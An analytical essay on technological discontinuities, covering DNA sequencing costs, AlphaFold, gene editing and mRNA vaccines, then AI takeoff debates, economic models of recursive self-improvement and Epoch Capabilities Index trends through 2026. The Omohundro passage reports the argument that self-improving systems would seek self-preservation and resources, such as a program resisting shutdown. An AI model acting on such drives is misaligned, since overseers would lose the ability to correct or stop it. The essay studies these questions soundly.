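A new kind of machine caused the drop in price. Until October 2007 NHGRI's figures came from Sanger sequencing, which reads a modest number of fairly long pieces of DNA. From January 2008 they came from "second-generation" instruments, which read vast numbers of short pieces at once. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the typical piece shrank from 500 or 600 bases (the chemical letters of DNA) to between 75 and 150 on the most common new machines. Short pieces are harder to fit together, so laboratories had to read each part of the genome about 30 times instead of six. The price of a base therefore fell by a factor of about 59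 in the year to July 2008, five times the factor for a whole genome. That put the price of a base nine years ahead of the trend since 2001, compared with five years for a genome.

DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* says the new machines achieved a decade of cost reduction in one year. This is about right for the cost per base but overstates the reduction in the cost per genome.

NHGRI's method also makes the change look more abrupt than it was. Its figures switch from the old machines to the new ones between one quarter and the next, although some laboratories had adopted the new ones earlier. McGowan (2008), in *#9: Your Genome, Now Available for a (Relative) Discount*, reports that sequencing James Watson's genome took two months and cost less than $1 million. Physics Today dates the work to 2007 and puts the cost at $2 million. At either price, Watson's genome was several times cheaper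 than NHGRI's average for the summer of 2007.

In Carlson's own series, the steep decline starts earlier still, and an observer would have seen it well before 2008. The price of reading a base fell 67-fold between 2003 and 2006, then 94-fold between 2006 and 2009.

The two products are also not quite the same. The later NHGRI figures are for sequencing in which a laboratory compares its short pieces of DNA with an existing human genome. This method depends on the original Human Genome Project, which took more than ten years and cost about $3 billion. Neither set of figures includes the cost of interpreting the results, which matters a great deal to a doctor.

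Output rose too, so accounting alone does not explain the break. The US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute sequenced about 1.5 billion bases a month in 2003, or 18 billion a year at that pace. It sequenced 42.8 billion in 2008 and 256 billion in 2009, and expected to sequence 1.1 trillion in 2010. Annual output therefore grew less than threefold from 2003 to 2008 and was expected to grow about 26-fold from 2008 to 2010.

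NHGRI's cost series ends in 2022 (Our World in Data, *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, 2023), but sequencing machines have continued to improve. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (Carlson, 2025) describes one that can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year, with about an hour of human work to start each run.

### Why writing DNA improved more slowly

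The price of reading DNA fell much faster than the price of writing it. In Carlson's data, the price of reading a base fell more than 6,000-fold between 2003 and 2009, while the price of a base in a finished synthetic gene fell about tenfold, from $4 to 39 cents. The synthesis price reached 2 cents in 2017. That is still a large decline, but its slower pace matters because an engineer who wants to redesign an organism has to write DNA as well as read it.

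DNA synthesis did not improve steadily either. *Updated, um, Carlson Curve for DNA Synthesis Productivity* (Carlson, 2007) reported that the amount of DNA one person could make in a day had stopped rising in about 2002 and had only just begun rising at its old pace again. These were short strands, and joining them into genes cost much more. Carlson hoped somebody would soon sell a machine that made whole genes, which he thought would "really change things". In 2025 he wrote that nobody had released relevant performance figures for a new synthesis instrument since 2008, though private machines had certainly improved.

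Carlson's explanation is economic. A faster computer chip needs more transistors, so customers who want more computing pay for ever more of them. But once a company has the right DNA sequence, one copy in a living cell can produce billions of copies of the product, so the company doesn't need to buy more. As far as Carlson could tell in 2022, for a decade the price per base had fallen about as fast as demand had grown, which left the industry's revenue roughly flat. Many synthesis firms went bankrupt or merged. This is a good reason to doubt that a curve for a biological technology will behave like Moore's law, even when both look straight on the same kind of graph.

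### AlphaFold at the protein contests

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested whether computers can predict protein shapes. The organisers give competitors the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet published.

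The main score runs from 0 to 100. For each prediction, the judges find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), then average the four percentages. The best team's median score on the hardest proteins was about 40 in 2016. In 2018 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, scored about 60. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 on all proteins. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to results from laboratory methods.

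Before 2018 the top score had risen little in a decade. Assuming a generous earlier trend of one point a year, the 20-point gain in 2018 represented 18 years of extra progress, and the further 27-point gain in 2020 represented another 25. But if the 2018 gain is treated as the start of a new trend of ten points a year, the 2020 result was less than a year ahead of it. These figures are rough because the proteins differ from contest to contest and scores cannot exceed 100. Still, AlphaFold is a stronger candidate for a discontinuity than sequencing, because each of its advances came with one program at one contest.

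Biologists benefited quickly, because by 2022 DeepMind and its partners had put more than 200 million predicted protein structures online for anyone to use. Any benefit to patients will take much longer, because knowing a protein's shape helps mainly at the start of drug development, and the drug must still go through years of trials.

### Synthetic cells and edited patients

The synthetic organism arrived in May 2010, nearly three years after it was forecast to be weeks or months away. *Rewriting the blueprint of life by synthetic genomics and genome engineering* describes how researchers assembled its genome of 1.08 million base pairs. They joined 1,078 overlapping pieces into 109 larger ones, then into 11, and finally into a complete genome, which they transplanted into a *Mycoplasma capricolum* cell. Ausman (2010), in *Recent neuroscience advances of interest to neurosurgeons, neurologists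 and neuroscientists*, says the work had taken ten years. At first, a single wrong base prevented the cell from dividing.

The 2010 cell was a landmark in a fairly steady series of advances. According to *Large-Scale de novo Oligonucleotide Synthesis for Whole-Genome Synthesis and Data Storage*, chemists made an infectious poliovirus in 2002, and in 2008 Venter's institute synthesised a bacterial genome about half the size of the 2010 cell's. The 2010 cell did not lead to an industry of made-to-order species. Peksaglam Seidel, Assad-Garcia and colleagues wrote in *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes* (2026) that researchers had so far demonstrated genome transplantation only within one group of closely related bacteria. Peksaglam Seidel's team revived dead cells by giving them synthetic genomes, which may make it easier to extend the method to other species.

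Gene editing has come much closer to routine medical use. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that they could program CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Other groups used it in human cells within months, and laboratories around the world soon adopted it because it was cheaper and easier to use than earlier editing tools.

The first CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, took eleven years to reach approval, which British regulators granted in November 2023 for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder. In the main sickle cell trial, 29 of 31 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. But only about 40 people had received the commercial treatment by the end of September 2025, according to its maker, Vertex. The company had estimated that 16,000 people with sickle cell disease were eligible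 in the United States alone.

The treatment explains much of the delay. Doctors collect the patient's blood-forming stem cells and send them away for editing, which takes months. They destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy before returning the edited cells. The US list price is $2.2 million. Cheaper DNA sequencing does almost nothing to remove these obstacles.

In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby named KJ Muldoon a treatment designed specifically for the mutation that prevented his liver from clearing ammonia. They had developed it remarkably quickly, in about six months, but for only one patient. In November 2025 officials at the US Food and Drug Administration outlined a way to approve such treatments on evidence from very few people, since a conventional trial is impossible when only one person has the mutation.

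Sequencing is becoming more widespread, but slowly. England's health service is sequencing up to 100,000 newborns in a study that began recruiting widely in 2024, and in 2025 the government said it wanted to offer the test to every newborn within ten years. If it meets that goal, routine sequencing at birth will arrive more than 25 years after the sharp fall in cost.

Prenatal screening for Down's syndrome is one use of sequencing that did spread fast. A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of DNA from the placenta, and a laboratory can screen for the condition by counting how many come from chromosome 21. Companies began selling the test in 2011, and some four to six million women had taken it by late 2017. This looks like a threshold effect, because the test was impractical until sequencing became cheap. The test also needed little new understanding of genes, as doctors had known since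 1959 that an extra chromosome 21 causes the condition. For most other uses, a sequence helps only once somebody knows what it means and has a treatment to offer.

Bioengineering has therefore mostly followed the reverse of the pattern Treder proposed. Sequencing costs and protein prediction broke from their trends, while medicine changed gradually. Treder's basic point still holds, since technical progress and its effects have differently shaped curves. But sudden advances in the laboratory were a very weak sign that sudden change would follow elsewhere.

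### The vaccines of 2020

The best evidence against this conclusion is the speed of the messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines against COVID-19. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for part of a virus, and the patient's cells make that part, which trains the immune system. Scientists in China released the virus's genome in January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within days, without needing a sample of the virus, and injected the first volunteer in March. Britain began vaccinating the public with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 8 December. The fastest previous vaccine, developed for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

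COVID vaccines had a sudden effect on society. By the end of 2021, more than half the world's people had received at least one dose. But the technology behind the mRNA vaccines had developed over decades. Researchers had made mRNA work in mice by 1990, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to stop it provoking a harmful immune reaction. This matches Treder's description of steady laboratory work followed by an abrupt effect on society.

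The speed came mainly from the pandemic emergency rather than from mRNA. Britain authorised the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a modified chimpanzee virus, on 30 December 2020. China approved a vaccine made from killed coronavirus, a much older method, the next day. Three quite different technologies therefore produced vaccines within a month of one another. Governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, regulators reviewed results as they came in, and the virus was so widespread that trials could finish quickly. Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people needed only 170 cases of the disease for its final analysis.

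The catalyst was thus a virus, whereas Treder had in mind a specific technical advance. The vaccines are therefore a good example of how fast society can adopt a technology it badly needs, but weaker evidence that progress in biology will itself cause a break. mRNA also did not keep its lead after the emergency. American regulators did not approve an mRNA vaccine for another disease until May 2024, when they approved one against respiratory syncytial virus. They had approved two conventional vaccines against that virus a year earlier.

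## Self-improving AI: the argument for a sudden takeoff and the replies

A DNA sequencer cannot design a better sequencer, so people still have to invent the next machine, however cheap sequencing becomes. AI may not have this limit, because an AI might be able to do AI research. If it did that research well enough, each advance would speed up the next. People who expect AI to cause a sudden break usually base their argument on this feedback. They call the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI a takeoff, and they disagree about whether it would take hours, years or decades.

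### The feedback argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine was the last invention people would ever need to make. He wanted this to happen, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

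These premises support Good's conclusion only as far as one better machine. An explosion also requires each machine to help enough with designing the next to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. Suppose the first machine is 10% better at design than its makers, the second is 5% better than the first, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine then designs a better one, as Good said, but ability levels off about 21% above the human starting point. If every machine is 10% better than the last, ability doubles about every seven generations, and whether that is sudden depends on how long a generation takes.

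Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at that September's Singularity Summit, that almost any system able to improve itself would have a reason to do so. He gave the example of an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in circles, burning fuel and gaining nothing. A system that can change its own design has an incentive to remove such flaws, and Omohundro claimed a theorem that a system without them must act like the rational agent of economics textbooks. More resources help with nearly any goal, so he expected such systems to have four drives, towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. For example, a chess program might protect itself from shutdown even if its programmer had never thought of the possibility.

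This argument is about motive and has little bearing on speed. A rational system would work on improving itself only while the gains justified the effort. Omohundro's software examples included better data compression and a better compiler, and gains of that kind run out, since there is a limit to how small a file can get.

Yudkowsky made bolder claims about speed in his 2008 blog posts. He argued that people have improved their tools and methods for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed nearly the same. An AI could rewrite the program that does its thinking, and the new program could look for the next change. He thought this could take a single AI far beyond everything else in the world within weeks or hours, and that it would then probably develop molecular nanotechnology as well. He also thought a steady rise that people could follow was unlikely, because the returns to self-improvement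 would have to diminish at a rate within a narrow range. If they diminished a little too fast, progress would stall, and if they diminished a little too slowly, it would accelerate too quickly for people to follow.

By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the size of those returns as an unsettled question. His technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* covers how fast a system's ability grows when it reinvests its cognitive gains, and the closing section describes the subject as an open problem.

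### Hanson's tool company

Robin Hanson thought Yudkowsky had misread how progress happens. The two argued in a long series of posts in late 2008, later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for runaway self-improvement.) Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keeping the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He agreed that tools help improve other tools, and that a set of them sometimes improves very quickly for a while. But he argued that these bursts usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy for long, so an investor would want to know why UberTool should be the fourth.

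The engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would improve rapidly, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have achieved much more even if he had travelled forward in time to see a modern computer. A useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

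Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far a winner gets ahead of its rivals. The lead is large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and small when firms buy inputs from one another, share standards and can find out what the others are doing. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs mainly because information had become much harder to keep secret.

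Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A mouse speeds up part of a programmer's work but leaves the programmer's brain unchanged. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the idea and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. He could at least cite a real team, but a single team that ran out of money is weak evidence for a general claim. Yudkowsky's distinction is reasonable, but nobody in 2008 had a system to test it on.

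The economist Bryan Caplan took Hanson's side in a post on the website Econlib (2013) and went further. He wrote that clever people do not get cleverer over time, even if they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. His readers replied that a program might edit its own source code, whereas people cannot edit their own brains, and that the process could level off far above human ability. Both replies seem right, and a nuclear explosion illustrates the second, since it levels off only after becoming very large.

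In 2023 a blogger known as 1a3orn searched the debate for predictions that anyone could check before superintelligence arrived. The blogger concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though other weightings could make it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Hanson had admired. These predictions concerned side issues, and neither man had said much that would show, fifteen years later, whether one program could get far ahead of all its rivals.

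### The next growth mode

Hanson, too, expected major change this century. In his 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he modeled two million years of estimated world output as three periods of exponential growth.

| Mode | Time for world output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
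| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

If a fourth mode of growth brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every nine to sixteen days. This result depends on the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years, which comes from the fitted curve and is shorter than any the world has sustained. At growth of about 3.5% a year, output takes 20 years to double. Using 20 years instead, and recalculating the speed-up from farming to industry to match, gives a next doubling time of one to five months. Hanson called the inference weak, and it rests on only two transitions. He thought the most likely cause of a new mode was emulations, software copies of human brains that firms could run in any number.

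So Hanson expected a larger change of slope than most of the 2007 minority had imagined. He thought many firms would share it, trading and copying as they did in earlier growth modes, whereas Yudkowsky expected one machine to leave the rest of the world behind. Either way, people living through it would experience an economy that doubles every few months as a sudden break. The debate was at least as much about who would hold power afterwards as about how abrupt the change would be.

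### A slow takeoff that is still fast

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave the gradual side a definition in a post called *Takeoff speeds*. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, several times what the world economy manages now, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. But it would give people warning, because they would see several years of very fast growth before the most extreme part began.

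Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to make, so if many people are trying to build something, somebody will build the worse version first. Companies should therefore already be using AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds AI that is superb at it. Believers in a fast takeoff often cite human evolution against this, since human and chimpanzee brains are biologically similar but only humans built a technological civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution was selecting for reproductive success and could pass over easy gains in intelligence for a very long time, whereas AI companies look for such gains because they are worth money.

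In the same month, AI Impacts reviewed about a dozen arguments for a jump around human-level AI. None convinced its researchers that a large jump was more likely in AI than in other technologies, though they considered the question open. They pointed out that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough and far enough to dominate the world, so someone has to show why AI self-improvement would be an exception. That is fair, but it doesn't rule out such an explanation.

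Christiano, Yudkowsky and several others debated the same question in online conversations in 2021. Christiano argued that valuable technology generally takes a lot of work, and that more people look for improvements where the rewards are larger, so a big industry leaves few easy improvements undiscovered. The Wright brothers could succeed first partly because the earliest aeroplanes were worth so little. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work. He added that a core research team often gains little from growing past fifty people, and that there isn't always an earlier, weaker product that does much of the same job.

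Rob Bensinger, who took Yudkowsky's side, thought base rates were nearly useless here, just as the history of earlier inventions was little help in predicting the power of the atomic bomb. He also argued that general intelligence had already allowed humans to take over the world. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, started from a probability of about 5% for a sudden jump, because such jumps are rare. He said he would raise it for something like nuclear weapons, which used entirely new physics, but he saw no reason to think the brain was a different kind of thing from existing neural networks.

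Apart from a bet on a mathematical olympiad, the participants struggled to find near-term events they disagreed about. Some relevant evidence has since come from *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic's account of its own work. It describes staff writing all their code by hand until 2023, then copying short snippets from chatbots, then from 2025 using agents that wrote and edited whole files. A mediocre assistant did come before a better one, as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky's supporters can still say that the important threshold lies ahead, which this history can't rule out.

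### When the loop speeds up

Economists have since turned the step missing from Good's argument into a number, usually called *r*. Let *S* be the performance of AI software and *R* the total research effort so far. Then *r* is the number of times *S* doubles each time *R* doubles:

*S* = *R*^*r*

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount it does each year is proportional to *S*. To double *S*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the AI doing the work has become twice as productive in the meantime. The ratio of each doubling time to the last is therefore:

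2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

| *r* | Work per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about nine years. No real machine could do this, so growth must hit some physical limit before then.

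Progress can still be gradual when *r* is above 1. At 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes more than six years if the first doubling takes a year. The length of that first doubling matters as much as *r*. If large numbers of fast AI researchers cut it to a month, the same improvement takes about six months. The range of values that give a manageable pace also looks wider on this model than Yudkowsky suggested, since people could follow the first few doublings at any *r* from 0.8 to 1.2.

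In every row of the table, the work gets harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that improvements can come faster even while each one takes more effort. It counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if each system in a sequence helps to build a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. If a doubling counts as a comparable improvement, no row meets that standard, including the two in which progress accelerates.

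Nobody knows *r* well. In a 2025 study for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated it from growth rates. Each year, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by two-thirds, while research staff and chips have roughly tripled, so *r* is about 1, the dividing line. They also list other estimates of this efficiency gain. One study found that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models, which would make *r* about 0.8. Another estimated tenfold growth for the whole process of building a model, which would make *r* about 2.1.

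### Chips, experiments and growth spurts

The simple model leaves out chips, but researchers test ideas by training trial models, which takes a lot of computing power, or compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If AI labour and experimental compute matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the software raises research output by a factor of the square root of two, or 1.41, instead of two. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.78 ÷ 1.41 = 1.26 times as long as the last, and the loop accelerates only if *r* is above 2.

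If extra thinking cannot replace experiments at all, more AI researchers add nothing beyond some point. Two of the same economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had tried in 2025 to measure how far one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

Compute may also limit what a better algorithm is worth. Researchers have found that recent algorithmic progress helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

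*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the compute used in training. With a fixed number of chips, capability stops at *T*² however good the algorithms become. The authors also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large models because they kept getting more compute. Researchers with a fixed supply might have looked for different methods.

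AI is likely to be better at some parts of the work than others. If two necessary steps each use half the compute, and AI eliminates the compute one of them needs, overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving. Similarly, chip software that runs at 50% of its theoretical maximum speed can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that ends this way a growth spurt. The start of a spurt would look much like the start of an explosion, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from a few months of fast progress.

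There is also a financial feedback loop. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which developers can spend on chips for training and experiments, and this could relieve the shortage of compute. This loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software, because it requires building chips and data centres. It is also much closer to Hanson's view, in which growth speeds up through trade and investment across many firms.

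### How much AI contributes in 2026

Part of the current disagreement over whether AI has begun to improve itself is about what the term means. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two economists who co-wrote the paper found people using "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback, for feedback strong enough to produce faster than exponential growth, and for progress that needs no people. It began long ago by the loosest of these definitions. The economists preferred to ask whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

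Their rough answer uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the score. When *r* is 1, the loop sustains an acceleration only if those 4.5 points more than double the research effort, which means an increase of more than about 15% per point.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the company's best model of February 2025. Over that period, its engineers went from little or no measurable benefit from AI to a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, they would have needed at least a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but was probably strengthening.

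Even the fourfold gain is probably too high. It came from a survey of Anthropic staff about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and technical workers in a wider METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Gains in engineering productivity also overstate the effect on research as a whole, which depends on compute too. But the conclusion is sensitive to the value of *r*. If *r* is 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 7% a point and the fourfold gain would pass it. The paper calls the calibration very rough, and the present data don't allow a more precise one.

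A public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as fast as possible gives more direct evidence. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. They average about 4% each, which closely resembles Hanson's accumulation of small insights. METR estimated from interviews that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed, and cost around $2,500. It then gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000 trying to beat it. The models made only small contributions, but at the rate estimated for people, $10,000 would buy only about a 4% gain.

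The models also started after people had taken most of the easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. The robot is very useful in a fresh orchard but much less useful in one that people have already picked over. If new research problems keep appearing, AI agents could contribute a lot without ever solving the hardest ones.

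The AI companies' own figures are more dramatic, but most of them measure activity. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with human researchers' decisions. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This comparison is more informative than the code count, because many people expected that choosing what to try would be the last part of research to be automated.

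At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Most of the rise came after late July, and he guessed that staff had just got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth the money. But spending is an input to research, and if a much larger research effort yields only the same rate of progress, *r* is lower than the earlier data implied.

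Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. By the definitions of Cunningham and colleagues, such an AI would not be enough for an intelligence explosion, because an automated laboratory can still run short of compute or easy ideas. But in its note, METR did not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

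In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its own AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though the company's own models made the ratings. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because even if Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only about a third faster.

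## AI progress since 2007: jumps or a steeper slope

The feedback argument is about the future, but one can also test AI's past progress for jumps, in the same way as progress in ships and explosives. Neither chess nor image recognition, the two AI trends in AI Impacts' study, had a ten-year jump, though both are famous for moments that looked like breaks.

### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the best chess program's rating rose in roughly a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The largest departure came in 2008, when the top rating was four years ahead of the trend. A strong new program, Rybka 3, had appeared just as the association moved some programs to a much faster computer. Other rating lists that kept their old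 hardware also jumped, so the new computer explains only part of the gain.

Most people remember 1997 instead, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The Swedish list did not cover Deep Blue, which was a purpose-built machine, but ordinary programs kept improving at their usual pace. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), machines took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human. Even with steady improvement, there is a particular day when a machine first beats the champion, and newspapers reported that event rather than the decades of progress behind it.

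In image recognition, AlexNet was much more of a surprise. This neural network won the 2012 round of ImageNet, an annual contest to label photographs. The best error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, a fall of 2.4 percentage points in a year. AlexNet got it down to 16.4%, which by AI Impacts' formula is a jump of

(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

A straight line is a poor model for error rates, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which gives four years, and with its reciprocal, which gives six. The choice of scale doubles the answer, and two earlier contests are too few to show which scale is right.

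AlexNet also led most of the field to switch to neural networks, the method behind nearly all of today's AI. A jump of three to six years was therefore enough to redirect the field, and a forecaster who waited for a ten-year jump would have missed it.

### A worked example on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Chess ratings and photo-labelling tests are poor measures of a system that can write programs and answer questions about law. Tests of broader ability usually stop being useful within one to three years, as models approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, provides a longer record by combining scores from different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which does not use a model's release date or the amount of computing power used to train it.

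The index borrows a formula from school examinations, where different pupils sit different papers. If *C* is a model's capability, *D* a test's difficulty and *α* the test's slope, the expected score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability *C* equals the test's difficulty *D* should score 50%. Epoch fits *C*, *D* and *α* to all the known results at once. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

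OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, in the edition of the index used for this example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the record to 130.0 in June 2024, so progress was about 3.3 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 135.9, less than three months after the previous record:

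(135.9 − 130.0) ÷ 3.3 − 0.2 ≈ 1.6 years

This is a discontinuity, but a small one. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167:

(167 − 130.0) ÷ 3.3 − 2.2 ≈ 9 years

Frontier AI was therefore about nine years ahead of the old trend, and no single model accounted for the lead. At least fourteen successive records separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Astra, and the two largest steps, both in late 2024, were six or seven points. AI Impacts applies its ten-year rule to one record at a time, so none of these records meets it. Under its method, rapid progress would also count as the new trend after o1-preview and the full o1, which set two surprising records about three months apart.

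The rate has been fairly constant since. Epoch puts it at 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. Before Astra appeared, Epoch fitted a trend line to the reasoning models. Extended to Astra's release date, the line gave a score of 165.3, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Astra was about as good as the trend implied.

### How far to trust the result

The nine-year figure depends heavily on the old rate of 3.3 points a year. Epoch refits the index whenever it adds results, and its table of 1 September 2026 gives GPT-4 126.2 instead of 125.8. It also gives o1-mini, released on the same day as o1-preview, a slightly higher score of 136.6. The first two rows below use the two editions of the index, and the others use slower or faster estimates of past progress that Epoch has published.

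| Old trend | Points a year | Lead after the step of September 2024 | Lead in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earlier edition | 3.3 | 1.6 years | 9 years |
| The same two models, September 2026 table | 3.0 | 2.0 years | 10 years |
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 0.9 years | 4 years |
| Record scores, December 2021 to April 2024 | About 8 | 0.6 years | 2.4 years |

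The first two rows probably exaggerate the speedup because they start the old trend at GPT-4, an unusually good model. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while no model since has led for much more than three months. Starting there makes the old trend look slow, because rivals spent the first year catching up. The last row avoids this by going back to 2021, but Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

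Uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone could change the result substantially. Epoch's 90% range for the score is 120.8 to 130.1, so the old rate could have been anywhere from zero to about 7 points a year. Globaia, a website that presents Epoch's data, shows GPT-4 at 122 and the record at 174. With those figures, the old rate was 6.3 points a year and the lead is between four and five years.

Comparing the slope in 2023 with the slope in 2026 also assumes that a gain of ten points means the same anywhere on the index, as Epoch intends. If ten points at the top represent less real improvement than ten points lower down, some of the measured acceleration is an effect of the scale. The mix of tests has shifted towards problems that need many steps of reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. That shift may fairly reflect what people want from AI, but it favours the newer models.

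Still, every row of the table shows a small jump in late 2024 and a large change of slope, with no single step close to ten years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. It then added one more result and repeated the test.

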